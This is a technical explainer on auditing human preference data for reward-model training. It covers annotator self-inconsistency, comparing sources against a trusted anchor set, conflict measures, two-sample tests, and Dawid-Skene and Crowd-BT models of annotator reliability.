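With d labels from the same person on the same pair, an analyst can estimate the first d terms of the series without bias. For p = 0.9, the true gap is 2.20. One label per person recovers 0.80 on average, two recover 1.20, and ten recover 2.01. The missing part shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the analyst wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Public voting sites collect far too few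 repeats for this. An early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, usually on different prompts.

A three-way question could reveal hidden groups even on sites where each visitor answers only once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) starts from the worst case for binary choices, in which half the annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if no annotator had any preference.

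Suppose annotators compare a short, a medium and a long answer. Half of them choose the longer of two neighboring lengths 90% of the time, and the other half choose the shorter one equally often. Across all annotators, every pair splits evenly. But if annotators choose the best of the three instead, about 45% choose the short answer, 45% the long one and 10% the medium one. Each answer would get a third if all annotators followed a single Bradley-Terry standard that split every pair evenly.

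Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics theorem to show that the whole distribution of tastes can be identified even if each person makes only one choice among three options. The theorem requires unlimited annotators, varied questions and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and relevance. Real preferences may not fit that formula. The method identifies the mix of tastes but not which group each label came from, and it can't help with a pool that already consists of binary choices.

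### Annotators remember, and they change their minds

The repeat method assumes that the second label is a fresh judgment. An annotator who remembers the first answer and copies it will seem more consistent than they are. Suppose all annotators share the same noisy standard, so the true gap is zero, but they copy their first answer half the time. Disagreement within annotators falls from 0.487 to 0.244, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.487 instead of zero, compared with 0.614 for a real conflict.

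A delay makes copying less likely. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI responses were, and repeated some pairs after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Reversing the order also exposes people who habitually choose the response on the left, since they will contradict themselves when the responses swap places. But if annotators change their standard during a long delay, perhaps because the vendor revised its guidelines, they will contradict themselves more often and the formula will understate the conflict.

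Annotators can change many of their answers within a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, or 59%. The form offered "about the same" as an answer, so some of the changes may have been moves to neutral rather than reversals. The repeat method is still valid because it subtracts this instability, but the instability limits how much persistent disagreement there can be. Disagreement between annotators on a forced choice can't exceed 50%, so if people contradict themselves 32% of the time, τ is at most 0.36.

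In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the largest measurements of self-inconsistency, from PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They used a language model's embeddings to find similar prompts rated by the same person, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
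|---|---:|---:|
| Minimum similarity of the two prompts | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM rate of 19.9% may be too low, because the average difference across all 683 pairs was 23.7 points, which is surprisingly high if four fifths of them differed by less than 15. The PluriHarms rate is probably too high, because it includes prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to differ in harm. Among 281 pairs of ratings on prompts with the same meaning, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

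Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated an identical exchange differently. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion, and 14 to people forming one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. They chose only inconsistent cases, so the 44 don't show how often people rate exact repeats differently. None of these rates can go directly into the formula for τ, since a person can change two ratings by 15 points and still prefer the same response.

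Discarding inconsistent annotators can change the labeling standard. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be mechanical, because someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to vary, but the filter favors stricter judges whatever the cause.

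Annotators can each be perfectly consistent and still interpret an instruction differently. One may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that checking each annotator's labels only against that person's other labels can't reveal this difference. Comparing annotators with each other reveals it as persistent disagreement, but the amount of disagreement alone isn't enough to determine whether they misread the instruction or hold different values.

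### What to record when collecting or buying data

Most of this information costs little to keep at the time of labeling and is difficult or impossible to reconstruct afterward. A buyer can write the following items into a contract:

- A source tag on every pair, fine enough to separate different tasks from the same vendor. It lets an auditor compare each source with the target standard, and sets a lower bound on persistent disagreement where sources labeled the same pairs.
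- The guideline version and the date of each label, along with the text of every version. An auditor can then check whether labels changed when the instructions did, and avoid mistaking a revision between two sessions for instability.
- A pseudonymous annotator ID that stays the same across batches. It makes it possible to link one person's choices on different prompts and to search for groups who label alike. This only works if each person labels enough pairs, so the contract should set a minimum.
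- Repeated labels on a few hundred pairs of each kind that might cause conflict, collected some days apart with the responses in reverse order, plus labels from other annotators on the same pairs. These separate persistent disagreement from noise. The record should include the order in which the responses appeared.
- Ties and refusals, with separate options for "equally good", "both bad" and "can't compare". Saravanan and colleagues show that a single "neither" button reveals only the combined share. If annotators also repeat these questions, an auditor can tell whether some people habitually decline to choose.
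- A short reason for at least a sample of labels. Reasons can show that annotators overlooked an error or read "helpful" in different ways, which neither repeats nor IDs can establish. They also help to catch processing bugs, as GPT-4's written critiques did in UltraFeedback.

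## Comparing known sources with the target standard

When every pair has a source tag, an auditor can measure each source against the target standard. The auditor collects a small set of trusted labels, trains reward models on separate sources to see which sources' labels each one predicts, tests whether two sources really differ, and repeats the comparison within each kind of prompt.

### Building an anchor set

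An anchor set is a small set of pairs labeled carefully under the target standard. The auditor draws pairs from every source, hides the original labels and source tags, and gives them to people who know the target guideline well. At least two of them should label each pair independently, with options for ties and "both bad", and then discuss any disagreements. If they can't agree on a pair, the guideline probably has a gap, and someone should fill it before the audit continues.

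A random sample may contain few pairs on which conventions could conflict. The auditor can oversample such pairs, for example those where one response refuses or is much longer than the other, and reweight them when calculating overall rates.

The most direct measure of a source's compatibility is the share of anchor pairs on which its labels match the anchor labels. When that share is near 50%, the 95% margin of error for n pairs is about 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 100 pairs and 5 for 400. So 100 pairs of one suspicious kind are enough to distinguish 20% agreement from 50%.

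Checking the rest of the pool requires a reward model trained only on target data, but few developers can afford the tens of thousands of anchor labels this takes. *CleanRM* (2026) addresses this shortage by combining a few clean labels with a large noisy set. Developers can also train on a source whose labels closely match those in the anchor set on every kind of prompt. Ratings can also supply target labels. The annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, but *CleanRM* bases its preferences on the dataset's ratings of harm severity, from 0 to 3, because the goal is a safety reward model.

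### The cross-prediction matrix

The auditor next runs the target model on each source and records how often it scores the chosen response higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts equal scores as half a match, which matters for automated judges that grade on a short scale. The auditor can also train a separate model on each source and test every model on held-out pairs from every source. The results form a matrix showing how well each model predicts each source's labels. Bai and colleagues' cross-test of helpfulness and harmlessness data produced such a matrix. Before splitting the data, the auditor should remove duplicates across sources, since Djuhera and colleagues found that the popular dataset TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback.

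*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) contains a matrix for HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and an 80,000-pair collection from Skywork. These are the results for ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models:

| Labels tested | Model trained on HH-RLHF | Model trained on Skywork | Model trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| Skywork | 74.0% | 92.6% | 82.6% |
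| UltraFeedback | 71.1% | 71.7% | 81.1% |

The matrix is easiest to read by row, because every model in a row is tested on the same labels, with the same noise. The HH-RLHF model matches only 72.2% of HH-RLHF's held-out labels, so the UltraFeedback model's 58.1% is less bad than it looks. But that is still only 36% of the way from chance to the HH-RLHF model's accuracy. On UltraFeedback's labels, the HH-RLHF model gets 68% of the way from chance to the UltraFeedback model's accuracy.

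This asymmetry could arise if HH-RLHF has many pairs that set a refusal against a compliant answer and UltraFeedback has few. The UltraFeedback model would then fail on these pairs because it had little training on them, while how the HH-RLHF model scores refusals would rarely matter on UltraFeedback. Splitting the HH-RLHF row into its helpfulness and harmlessness parts would test this explanation. No entry in the matrix is below 50%, so no source reverses another overall, but one could still reverse part of another.

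### Reading an agreement rate

Random mistakes can't push agreement below 50%. If a model would match a fraction a of a source's intended labels, and the source flips a fraction e of them at random, the observed agreement is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(a − ½)

If a source agrees with the model on 80% of pairs and 20% of its labels are then flipped at random, agreement falls to 68%. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, random flips move the rate toward 50% without crossing it. Near ties have a similar effect. A rate whose whole margin of error lies below 50% therefore suggests that the source systematically reverses the model's preferences on at least some pairs.

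A rate near 50% has several possible explanations, and the score of the source's own model helps to separate them.

| Target model on the source's labels | Source's own model on held-out labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 50% | Similar | Compatible overall, with possible local conflicts |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | Noise or near ties |
| Near 50% | High | Unfamiliar prompts, a different standard, or a mixture of agreement and reversal |
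| Reliably below 50% | High | Reversal |

If a model trained on a source predicts that source's labels well, the labels follow some learnable rule. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an open reward model on HH-RLHF. The version trained only on other datasets matched 57% of the labels, and the version also trained on HH-RLHF matched 74%. Much of the first version's disagreement was therefore learnable and not noise. The 74% may be somewhat too high, since the second version had trained on data from the same set. Training on HH-RLHF also turned matches into mismatches on 8% of all pairs.

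Near ties have small score gaps. Djuhera and colleagues found that gaps in HelpSteer cluster around zero, while those in UltraFeedback are more spread out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement for a source that follows the target should be about 50% at a gap of zero and 88% at a gap of two. If agreement rises with the gap like this, the low overall rate probably comes from near ties. Agreement that stays low or falls as the gap grows points to a conflict, or to a model that gives large gaps to pairs it ranks wrongly.

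Models are often wrong outside their training data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that leading reward-modeling methods failed on prompts from a different distribution. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The training objective therefore does not determine how the model ranks kinds of pairs that are missing from the target data.

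Attributing a low score to noise without further evidence is therefore risky. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper on an extension of HelpSteer2, cites an experiment in which a Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF scored below 55% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, and gives noisy labels as the explanation. Yet models trained on the same two datasets matched 82.6% and 74.0% of Skywork's labels in the matrix above. The experiments used different models and tests, so noise may have contributed, but it can't be the only factor. Anchor labels on the disputed pairs can settle such questions, because they don't depend on any reward model.

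### Hummer's conflict measure

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, propose a single number for the conflict within a dataset, which they call Alignment Dimension Conflict. It applies to a dataset divided into n dimensions, such as helpfulness and honesty. They first train a reward model on everything and record its accuracy u_s on each dimension s. They then make n copies and train copy i further on dimension i alone, which changes its accuracy on dimension s to u_i,s. The measure squares every loss on the other dimensions, ignores gains, and averages:

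Conflict = (1/n) × the sum over i of [ 1/(n − 1) × the sum over s ≠ i of min(u_i,s − u_s, 0)² ]

If further training on helpfulness lowers harmlessness accuracy by 8 points, and further training on harmlessness lowers helpfulness accuracy by 6, the conflict is the mean of the squared drops, (64 + 36)/2 = 50. Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 1,000 steps on the whole dataset and 4,000 steps on one dimension, and tested it on 1,000 pairs per dimension.

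| Dataset | Dimensions | Conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.04 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.23 |
| Hummer | 6 | 14.35 |
| Hummer, with adaptive sampling | 6 | 11.04 |
| Hummer-F, filtered, with adaptive sampling | 6 | 9.62 |

Hummer is a selection of UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 sorted by dimension into accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Adaptive sampling draws more training pairs from the dimensions where the model is doing badly. Squaring the losses makes the differences between datasets look larger. If Wu and colleagues measured the losses in percentage points, a typical loss is about 9 points for HH-RLHF and 3 for the best version of Hummer, which is a threefold difference instead of a ninefold one.

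An auditor can use the same procedure with sources in place of dimensions, but a high value doesn't prove that the sources' standards oppose each other. A model that trains for 4,000 steps on one kind of data may forget what it learned about another. Further training on a random sample of the whole pool would show how much accuracy changes without a shift to one source. Auditors also shouldn't expect the measure to reach zero, because it counts chance losses and ignores chance gains. With 1,000 test pairs per dimension, sampling error alone could add up to about 2. Hummer's low score may also partly reflect cleaner data, since Wu and colleagues dropped more than half of the initial 100,000 pairs for having small score gaps. The full table of gains and losses is more useful to an auditor than the average because it shows which sources affect each other.

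### Testing two sources on the same pairs

Differences between sources can arise by chance, and comparisons made with a reward model are affected by its errors. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gives a test that needs no reward model. The test checks whether, for every pair of responses, two groups of judges are equally likely to prefer the first.

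Suppose each source labels a pair k times, and the first response wins X times in one source and Y times in the other. The pair contributes

[ k(X² − X + Y² − Y) − 2(k − 1)XY ] / [ 2k(k − 1) ]

and the test statistic T is the sum over all pairs. The general version also allows different numbers of labels per source. The squared difference between two observed win rates is usually positive even if the true rates are equal. Subtracting X and Y corrects for this, so the expected contribution is zero when the sources agree. If their true probabilities are p and q, it is k(p − q)²/2.

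With two labels from each source, a pair contributes 1 to the formula if each source is unanimous but the two disagree, −½ if both sources split one to one, and 0 otherwise.

To judge whether T is large, the auditor can shuffle the labels. For each pair, they pool the labels from both sources and randomly reassign them, keeping the number from each source the same. They then recalculate T. The p-value is the share of several thousand shuffles that produce a T at least as large as the observed one. The test assumes that there are no ties and that labels are independent. The second assumption fails when a few annotators each label hundreds of pairs. For rankings, Rastogi and colleagues shuffle each person's entire ranking instead of the comparisons derived from it. An auditor can similarly move all of an annotator's labels together.

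Suppose two vendors each label the same 400 pairs twice. On 60 of the pairs, one vendor chooses the thorough answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, and on the rest their probabilities are equal. The expected value of T is 60 × 0.8², or about 38, while shuffling produces values around zero with a standard deviation of at most about 9, so the test would almost certainly detect the conflict. Rastogi and colleagues prove that when each source labels every pair of d responses k times, the k needed to detect a difference is proportional to 1/(dε²), where ε measures the typical difference in probability. The number of labels needed per pair therefore falls as the number of responses grows.

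Each source must label a pair at least twice, because no test can work with single labels without further assumptions. Suppose one source chooses at random every time it labels a pair, while the other always gives the same answer for a given pair and favors the first response on a random half of the pairs. Their single labels agree half the time, exactly as they would if both sources chose at random every time. Most merged pools have no shared pairs, so the auditor usually has to send a common sample to each vendor or run each automated judge on it. The auditor can avoid the need for shared pairs by treating all thorough-versus-terse pairs as repeats of one comparison, but this assumes that the sources' prompts are otherwise alike.

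Comparing Bradley-Terry scores fitted separately to each source can show a false difference or miss a real one. Adding the sloppy answer to the earlier example reversed the fitted order of the thorough and terse answers. Two sources with identical annotators but different sets of responses can therefore get opposite rankings, and more data would only make the false difference more significant. The comparison would miss the difference if one source split evenly on all pairs of three responses, while in another A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 80% of the time. Both sources would get three equal scores.

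Assuming a Bradley-Terry model might in theory reduce the number of labels needed. Rastogi and colleagues leave this question open, but their test was equally powerful in simulations with and without such a structure.

The researchers also tried the test on real data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where some workers compared items directly and others rated them. After the ratings were converted to comparisons, the two kinds of labels differed significantly across six tasks with 74 items (p = 0.003). The difference was clearest for guessing people's ages from photos (p = 0.001), and the test found no significant difference for counting spelling mistakes (p = 0.657). HH-RLHF contains direct comparisons and UltraFeedback contains converted ratings, so collection method is another reason the two datasets might differ.

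A significant result shows only that two sources differ. A vendor that prefers thorough answers 90% of the time differs from one that prefers them 70% of the time, yet both usually prefer the thorough answer. To establish incompatibility, the auditor must also check that, for some type of answer pair, most of one source's labels favor the answer that most of the other's reject.

### Repeating the comparison within kinds of prompt

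An overall agreement rate can hide a conflict that affects only some of a source's pairs, as in the earlier example of the vendor that rewards warnings. If the target model agrees with the source's labels on 75% of the pairs in nine tenths of the data and on 20% of the rest, the overall rate is 69.5%. That seems normal because it is close to the 70–80% that Djuhera and colleagues found in four open datasets.

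The auditor therefore repeats the earlier steps for each kind of prompt. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model sort prompts into 12 task categories, such as math, coding and information seeking. These categories are a reasonable start. Sensitive requests probably need their own category, as do pairs whose responses differ in an obvious way, such as in length or in whether they refuse.

The categories used to group response pairs must not depend on which response was chosen. If the auditor separates pairs where the chosen response is longer from pairs where it is shorter, any reward model that scores longer responses higher will agree with the labels in the first group more often, whether or not the sources conflict. The auditor can safely group pairs where one response is at least twice as long as the other, then count how often the longer response was chosen in each source.

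Testing more categories also produces more false alarms. Twelve prompt categories in four sources give 48 comparisons, of which two or three will pass a 5% significance test by chance. The auditor can require a p-value below about 0.001, or confirm each suspicious category on fresh pairs.

### Length, response writers and prompt mix

Two sources with the same convention can have different agreement rates because their data differ, most simply in the mix of prompts. For example, information seeking makes up 51% of HelpSteer and 37% of ORPO, another open dataset, while math makes up 29% of ORPO. Suppose the target model matches 80% of labels on information seeking and 60% on math in each of two sources. A source with 80% information seeking and 20% math would score 76%, and one with the reverse mix would score 64%. Weighting the categories the same way in both sources removes this difference.

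For length, the auditor can compare pairs with responses of similar length, or fit a logistic regression to each source:

log odds that the source prefers the first response = β × (target score difference) + γ × (length difference)

A negative β means that the source's labels tend to go against the target model's preferences even between responses of equal length. But the conventions may disagree about length itself. If the target standard favors short answers and a vendor favors long ones, controlling for length would remove that conflict from the results, so the auditor should calculate agreement with and without the control. If a low agreement rate recovers only with the control, length contributes to the disagreement, and the auditor can use anchor labels to check whether length matters under the target standard.

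Differences in which models wrote the responses can have a similar effect. A reward model trained on responses from one group of chatbots may misjudge the style of another, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that measured accuracy can be misleading when the responses being scored differ from those in the test data. The auditor can therefore restrict the comparison to pairs written by the same models.

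A regression can hold several such features constant at once. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo tag responses with 19 features and gave each prompt its own intercept, so that each coefficient reflected differences between responses to the same prompt. The best control is still to have every source label the same sample, because the prompts, lengths and writers are then identical.

### UltraFeedback under a safety scorer

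*Helpful or Safe?* applies this kind of comparison to UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected labels, which developers used to train the open chatbots Zephyr and Tülu 3. The researchers rescored 500 random pairs with three scorers.

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, default score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 45.2% |

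*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that rates a response on separate qualities and uses a second network to weight those ratings for each prompt. Its safety rating was trained on BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset. The researchers conclude that the labels fit a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety better than a universal standard of quality.

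The reported p-value for the difference between the safety score's agreement rate and chance is 0.033. An agreement rate of 45.2% means 226 matches out of 500. Guessing would produce 250 on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 11.2. The result is 2.15 standard deviations below that average, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.032, or 0.036 with the usual continuity correction. Both are close to the reported value, but the 95% interval of 40.8% to 49.6% barely excludes the 50% expected by chance.

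The p-value also assumes that the researchers chose the safety score in advance. ArmoRM has 19 ratings, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). If all 19 were independent and performed no better than chance, the probability that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.033 is about 47%. Safety was the obvious choice for this question, so a search through all 19 seems unlikely, but testing the safety score on a second sample would remove the doubt.

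Even if the result is real, the reversal may be small. A scorer that guessed on 90% of the pairs and opposed every label on the other 10% would agree with 45% of the labels. Most of the gap between 73.0% and 45.2% is the difference between an informative scorer and a nearly uninformative one, so the gap makes the conflict look much larger than it may be.

The safety score may also be used outside its domain. About half of UltraFeedback's prompts are ordinary information seeking, where both responses are usually safe, so the score may depend on an incidental feature. Length is a plausible one, because a longer response has more room for something objectionable. In the version of UltraFeedback that Dong and colleagues pooled, the preferred response is about a third longer on average. A safety score with a slight bias against length could therefore favor the preferred response in fewer than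 50% of pairs without any conflict over safety. A bias toward long, cautious answers would raise that percentage and hide part of a real conflict.

The two high rates are not fully independent evidence either. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) notes that ArmoRM learned some of its ratings from UltraFeedback, so we would expect its default score to match UltraFeedback's labels. The Skywork model was trained without UltraFeedback, so its 73.0% is better evidence that the labels reflect a widely shared idea of helpfulness.

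If UltraFeedback's labels trade safety for helpfulness, the safety score should fall far below 50% on sensitive prompts and stay near 50% on harmless ones. If length is responsible, agreement should be slightly below 50% on both, and return to 50% when the responses are equally long. A random sample of 500 pairs probably contains too few sensitive prompts to distinguish these explanations, so an auditor would need to select a few hundred pairs with sensitive prompts and have people label them under the target standard.

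## Dawid-Skene models of individual annotators

If a pool records who gave each label, an auditor can look for conflicts one annotator at a time. The basic method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate unknown correct labels and each person's error rates together. With preference labels, an auditor can use the method to find annotators who reliably choose the opposite of what others choose, but it assumes that every pair has one correct label.

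### A hidden true label

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes one of Dawid and Skene's examples, in which five anesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. In the model, each patient has a true category that no one observes. Each anesthetist has a confusion matrix, a table with one row per true category that gives the probability of each answer. For example, an anesthetist's row for truly fit patients might give a 90% probability of answering "fit" and a 10% probability of answering "unfit."

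We could fill in these tables by counting if we knew the true categories, and we could infer the likely categories with Bayes' rule if we knew the tables. Since we know neither, expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. It starts with a guess at the categories, such as the majority vote, uses it to estimate the tables, uses the tables to re-estimate the categories, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. No round makes the fit worse, but EM can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

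The model also assumes that annotators make errors independently of one another, given an item's true category. With two categories and R annotators, the model has 2R + 1 unknowns: two error rates per annotator and the share of positive cases. The annotators' answers supply 2^R − 1 independent frequencies. Two annotators are therefore too few, with five unknowns and three frequencies, and three are just enough, with seven unknowns and seven frequencies. Four annotators leave six spare frequencies, which can be used to test whether the model fits.

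Walter and Irwig fitted the model to three radiologists who looked for thickened lung linings in the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. They estimated that the second radiologist missed 36% of true cases and the others missed 24% and 25%. They note that the second radiologist may have been less accurate or used different diagnostic criteria, and that the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other. An auditor of preference data faces the same ambiguity, because a low estimated accuracy shows only that an annotator disagrees with the consensus.

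### The updates for preference labels

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the model to preference pairs. The hidden truth t for a pair is that response A is better, that response B is better, or that they tie. Write C_j(t, k) for the probability that annotator j answers k when the truth is t, and π_t for the share of pairs whose truth is t. The first step estimates the truth for each pair:

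P(truth is t) = π_t × the product of C_j(t, j's answer) over the pair's annotators, divided by the sum of this expression over all three values of t

The second step updates the confusion matrices and the shares:

C_j(t, k) = the sum of P(truth is t) over pairs where j answered k, divided by the same sum over all pairs that j labeled

π_t = the average of P(truth is t) over all pairs

For a worked example, ignore ties, let A and B be equally common truths, and give each annotator a single accuracy. Three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 vote A, A and B. The third annotator is wrong 90% of the time, so a vote for B is what we would expect from them if A is better:

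- P(these votes if A is better) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648
- P(these votes if B is better) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

The odds for A are 324 to 1. The first two votes alone would give odds of 36 to 1, and the third annotator's vote for B multiplies those odds by nine. If the third annotator had also voted for A, the odds would have dropped to 4 to 1. In the next step, this pair counts as 0.997 of a correct answer for each of the first two annotators and 0.997 of a wrong answer for the third.

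An annotator with an accuracy of 0.5 has no effect on the odds, while one at 0.1 is as informative as one at 0.9. This distinction is useful in an audit because a filter that drops everyone who often disagrees with the majority would remove both the 0.5 and the 0.1 annotator, although the latter may be carefully following an opposite rule. The red-teaming workers in HH-RLHF, who were told to choose the more harmful response, would resemble the 0.1 annotator if other annotators had judged the same pairs for harmlessness.

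### Crowd-BT

The Dawid-Skene model needs several labels on each pair. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combine annotator reliability with the Bradley-Terry model, so that what an annotator does on one pair also informs the scores of items in other pairs. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each item i a score s_i and each annotator k a reliability η_k, the probability of agreeing with the true preference:

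P(k prefers i to j) = η_k × σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) × σ(s_j − s_i)

With a reliability of 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0.5, the probability is always one half, so the annotator's labels have no influence on the scores. At 0, the formula reverses every preference, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the annotator's malice or misunderstanding of the labeling criteria. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the reliabilities.

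Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 judgments in which 624 people compared pairs of texts from a set of 491 and chose the one that was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the correct order, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry and 66.9% for Bradley-Terry fitted to majority verdicts. The improvement is modest, perhaps because most of these annotators were good. The model rated about half of them as perfect, but the annotators gave only about 20 labels each on average, so luck probably explains some of those ratings.

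Crowd-BT works best when the same items appear in many comparisons, but in most preference pools a response appears only once or twice. An auditor could instead compute the scores with a reward model and fit its parameters together with the annotator reliabilities, which would also allow for pairs with a single label.

### When the majority is reversed

In both models, if we swap every true label and replace each accuracy p with 1 − p, the probability of the observed labels stays the same. In the worked example, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 would give odds of 324 to 1 for B. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) describes this symmetry for misclassified data in general and removes it with a constraint, such as requiring the correct category to always be more likely than any wrong one. That is reasonable for doctors,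 but in an audit it assumes what the audit is supposed to check, because most of a pool's annotators may have followed a convention that opposes the target standard.

In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators prefer thorough answers and 40% prefer terse ones, the model would separate the two groups well if each pair had enough labels. It would estimate the larger group's accuracy at about 0.9 and the smaller group's at about 0.1, and infer that the thorough answer is nearly always better. If the developer wanted brevity, nearly all the inferred labels would be wrong.

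Chen and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 100 annotators, who judged 400 pairs ten times each. One version of Crowd-BT started with every annotator set as perfectly accurate, while another started with each annotator's accuracy on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average reliability | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone perfect at the start | Crowd-BT, five known pairs |
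|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.909 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.667 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.500 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.333 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.166 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

In the last row, the two Crowd-BT results add up to 100%, as they would if one ranking were the exact reverse of the other. The labels already contained the right ranking, and five known pairs were enough to choose its direction. At an average of 0.5, the first version probably found the right direction by luck, because its starting Bradley-Terry scores happened to be closer to the right ranking than to its reverse.

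For an audit, the known pairs should come from the anchor set. The auditor fixes each anchor pair's true label to its anchor label and runs the updates as usual on the rest. An annotator's accuracy then measures agreement with the target standard instead of with the majority.

Some models can't represent a reversed annotator. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentively chatbot users vote when they compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentiveness ranges from 0, for someone who clicks at random, to 1, so a user who consistently preferred the weaker model's answers would also get a 0. The estimate also depends on outside information about how often the stronger model is better. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive if that model is better 60% of the time, or may be guessing on four fifths of their votes if it is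 always better. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of samples to determine how often it is better.

### Golden questions as anchors

Companies that buy annotations often mix in golden questions, which are pairs with known answers that look like ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the answers to these questions must be certain and that their format must match the rest. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident and suggest that human experts check them. In most of six datasets, a Skywork reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

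They then compared two kinds of test questions with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. One kind was chosen by reward-model confidence, and the other contained an explicit instruction, such as "select the first option". Failing the first kind better predicted poor performance on ordinary pairs, because even careless annotators could spot and obey the explicit instructions. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since annotators may learn to recognize a small set.

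Golden questions can set the direction of a Dawid-Skene fit, but choosing them for certainty leaves out the pairs on which conventions conflict. Labels taken from a reward model also carry over the convention of its training data. An auditor should therefore add anchor pairs whose label is clear under the target guideline but that annotators might disagree about, such as two correct responses of very different lengths.

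Testing for a reversal takes few such pairs. An annotator who is right 10% of the time will get three or fewer of ten right in 99% of cases, while one who is right 90% of the time will do so in about one case in 100,000. Measuring how careful an annotator is takes many more labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate that an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator in PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer or UltraFeedback to tell a fully attentive person from one who sometimes guesses. Many pairs in these datasets are close calls, on which even careful people disagree. The paper proposes asking annotators the same question twice instead, which reveals guessing but not which convention someone follows.

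### Annotators with few labels

Suppose an annotator labels three pairs and disagrees with the inferred truth on all of them. Their estimated accuracy is 0, so the model treats their labels as perfectly reversed, and a single vote from them outweighs everyone else's. But an annotator guessing at random would disagree on all three pairs one time in eight.

The usual remedy is a prior, which acts like a few imaginary labels added to each annotator's record. If each annotator starts with eight correct answers and two wrong ones, someone who gets none of three right has an estimated accuracy of 8/13, or 0.62. Someone who gets none of 50 right still ends up at 8/60, or 0.13. The prior therefore prevents a false alarm about the first annotator while still flagging the second.

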